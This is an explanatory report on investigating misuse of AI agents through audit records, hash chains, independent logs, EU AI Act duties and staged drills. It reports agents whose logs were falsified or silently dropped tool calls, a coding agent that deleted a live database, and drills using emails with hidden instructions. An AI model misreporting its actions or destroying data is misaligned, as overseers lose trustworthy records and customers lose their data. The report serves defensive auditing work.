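Theft and a mailing are the hardest pair to tell apart. The best record for this is a log of where the file went next, kept by a system that neither the manager nor the agent controls, such as the contractor's download log.

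The value of an approval record as evidence also depends on which system writes it. Zhao gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no record of permitting it. The firm can show only that the agent's own interface logged a click under a user's account. For another email, the server logged a person's approval of the recipient and the exact attachment three seconds before the agent sent it. This record is much better evidence, although it doesn't show whether the approver read the attachment.

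### How evidence combines

If the campaign the manager declared doesn't exist, the check fails. A failed check is 20 times more common in misuse than in legitimate use, so it raises the odds of misuse from 1:100 to 20:100, a probability of about 17%. Suppose the mail gateway also shows the file going to an address nobody recognises, which is five times more common in misuse. If the two findings are independent, the odds rise to 100:100, or 50%.

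The general rule for two records, R₁ and R₂, is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(R₁ | M) / P(R₁ | L) × P(R₂ | M, R₁) / P(R₂ | L, R₁)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the second record among sessions that already contain the first. It equals the second record's likelihood ratio across all sessions only if the two records are independent within misuse sessions and within legitimate ones.

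Instead of the gateway log, the second record could be a reasoning trace in which the agent wrote that the export was for the same non-existent campaign. Taken alone, such a trace might also be five times more common in misuse. But the agent copied the campaign number from the declaration, and would have done so whether a thief invented the number or an honest manager mistyped it. The last fraction is therefore one, and the probability stays at 17%. If the second record depended only partly on the first and the last fraction were 2, the probability would rise to 29%.

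The same mistake can clear a guilty person. A thief who names a real campaign as their purpose will have a declaration, a trace and perhaps an approval that all match the marketing calendar. These look like separate evidence of innocence, but they all depend on the thief's false statement. A company therefore gains more by adding a record that the user can't influence than by adding another that repeats the user's account.

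### A tamper-evident log, step by step

Records are useful only if nobody has altered them. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The version in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, works roughly as follows:

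1. The logging software starts from a fixed value, h₀.
2. For each event it writes a numbered entry eₙ, computes hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ), and stores the result with the entry. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.
3. To check the log, someone repeats the calculation from the start. The first fingerprint that doesn't match shows where the chain breaks.
4. From time to time, the company lodges the latest fingerprint somewhere it can't change, such as a public timestamping service.

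If the manager edits the export line from 48,000 rows to 4,800, the fingerprint stored with that line no longer matches. If the manager replaces that fingerprint too, the next one no longer matches. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from that line onwards, and the forged chain will pass the check. Only the copy lodged in step 4 exposes this forgery. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept inside the operator's systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

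The method is old and well tested. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it from Haber and Stornetta's early work on timestamping to Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of website certificates across the internet.

A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that they were true when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They gave it a hash chain and then made it falsify its own record in 28 runs. The chain verified in all 28, although aider had left out a reply from the model in half of them and added a sentence the model never wrote in the other half.

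A chain also can't reveal an entry that was never written. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. If the agent never logged the fourth, its log is the same as if that email had never been sent, so no test of that log can detect the omission.

### A second writer

Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second record outside the agent's software. It logged every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A script then compared the two records. Anything only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the agent's record was an invention or an alteration.

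In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The script caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it correctly flagged some that had lost entries. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, had been dropping tool calls whenever it rejected a reply from the model, without leaving any sign of a gap in its records.

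Careful reading was a poor way to detect altered records. On an earlier set of records, one language model flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies.

The outside record took up 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, or 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers stored it. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a similar record. The tests used tasks of at most seven minutes. A company that controls both records could falsify both, but the model's provider can supply a third copy. When the researchers retrieved one provider's records of 708 calls, all of them matched.

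A second writer would make the manager's export line trustworthy, but it would not reveal the manager's purpose.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Under the Act's basic rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention prompts, reasoning traces or purposes.

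Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep whichever of these logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, according to the privacy association IAPP.

None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain data, though this helps only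 if the order arrives before the data is deleted.

A six-month retention period would be long enough for a leak that surfaced after three weeks, and much longer than Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025. But an agent that exports customer lists for a sales team would not normally count as high-risk, so the company would have to choose its own retention period.

### Standards for audit trails and identity

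Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open, but most are unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, has been published. (Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply.) According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

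The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is also working on agents. Its September draft on agent identity, AIMS, requires tamper-evident audit records and states that a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not authorisation by itself. However, the minimum fields for those records include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent had exported the customer table but not where it sent the file.

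*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another IETF draft, for an audit format with hash chains and optional signatures, and notes that Article 12 doesn't require such cryptographic protection. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for making agents easier to investigate, finds that no identity standard in production use traces an action's authorisation back to the person who originally gave it. A company that waits for these standards may have to investigate its next incident before they are ready, so it should at least log the person, agent, permission and destination for every export.

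### The privacy objection

Storing everything an agent reads creates a second copy of a company's most sensitive material. The tool result from the manager's export could contain all 48,000 customers' details, so a thief who broke into the audit log could steal them without accessing the customer database. Prompts also contain things that staff would not put in an email to their employer, such as questions about their health or complaints about a colleague. In the invented company, full logging would expose the people in 99,980 honest sessions to help investigate the other 20.

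EU data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, including its limits on how much personal data a company collects and how long it keeps it. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for planning retention. That baseline covers the logs the Act requires, but doesn't automatically justify keeping every prompt and reasoning trace.

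The company could keep full prompts and traces for a short time by default, and for a year whenever an agent exports a whole table. The type of action is a better trigger for longer retention than suspicion, because misuse that resembles ordinary work rarely looks suspicious before the short period ends. This rule would cover every full-export theft but only 2,020 sessions, or 2% of the total. It also applies to honest and dishonest managers alike, so the longer retention doesn't imply an accusation.

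The company can reduce the harm further by encrypting the prompts and traces and splitting the key between, say, its security team and its staff representatives, so that neither can read them alone. It should also log each time the two groups open a file.

Deleting old material need not break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from fingerprints of the contents, not the contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents but keeps the fingerprints and the outcome of each decision, so the chain still verifies. If the contractor later produces a copy of an erased message, the company can check it against the fingerprint, but a fingerprint can't restore a message that nobody kept. Someone could also easily guess a short message and test the guess against its fingerprint, so the software should add a random value before computing the fingerprint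 and erase that value along with the text.

Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking which records would still exist after 90 days. The company in the example might reasonably keep all permissions, approvals and destinations for that long, but full inputs only for exports of whole tables.

### A drill

Before an incident, a company can test its choices about what to record by staging sessions whose causes it knows. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make such sessions comparable. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the published account, the cause was a database shared between development and the live site. The researchers rebuilt the situation twice, once with tests that used the live database and once with tests that used a temporary one. Agents wiped the live data in about half of the sessions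 with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. The two versions differed only in the suspected cause, so the result supports that explanation.

Their experiment tests causes, while a drill tests whether investigators can recognise a cause from the records. The same pairing works for both:

1. Fill a copy of the customer database with invented people.
2. Stage pairs of sessions that differ in one cause. In one pair, the agent reads the same email with and without a hidden instruction. In another, two employees type the same request, but one has secret orders to pass the list to a pretend buyer.
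3. Have someone outside the investigation keep the list of true causes, and work out which pairs the stored records could separate.
4. Give the investigators only the records that would have survived for three weeks. For each session, they name a cause and the record that supports it, or say that the records can't decide.
5. Repeat the exercise with one more type of record and investigators who haven't seen the sessions before.

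If the theft and the mailing left the same entries, "can't decide" is the right answer, and an investigator who correctly guesses theft should get no credit. In the bank experiment by Yun and colleagues, restoring the missing table of labels raised the number of Claude Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49 out of 64. But the number of answers that the supplied evidence justified, including correct refusals to answer, rose from 26 to 49. Anyone scoring a drill only on correct answers would have concluded that the table was hardly worth keeping.

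The drill should also include deliberately damaged evidence. Zhao proposes deleting fields, removing the independent log, or cutting entries from a signed log and re-signing it, then counting how often investigators wrongly report a violation. Zhao has not yet run this test.

A small drill may produce no wrongful accusations even if the method's true error rate is high. By the statistical bound that Wang and colleagues use, an event that never occurs in 15 trials could still have a true rate as high as about 20%. With 30 trials the limit is 11%, and getting it below 1% takes about 380. The company has 2,000 legitimate full exports a year, so even a 1% error rate would mean 20 false accusations a year, as many as there are real thefts. Staging 380 honest exports by hand would be tedious, but the company could use ordinary past sessions whose purpose it has confirmed with the people involved.

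The company can also use the results to decide which records to stop keeping. If investigators can tell thefts from mailings with a log of destinations, and the reasoning traces add nothing for any pair, the company has good reason to delete the traces sooner.
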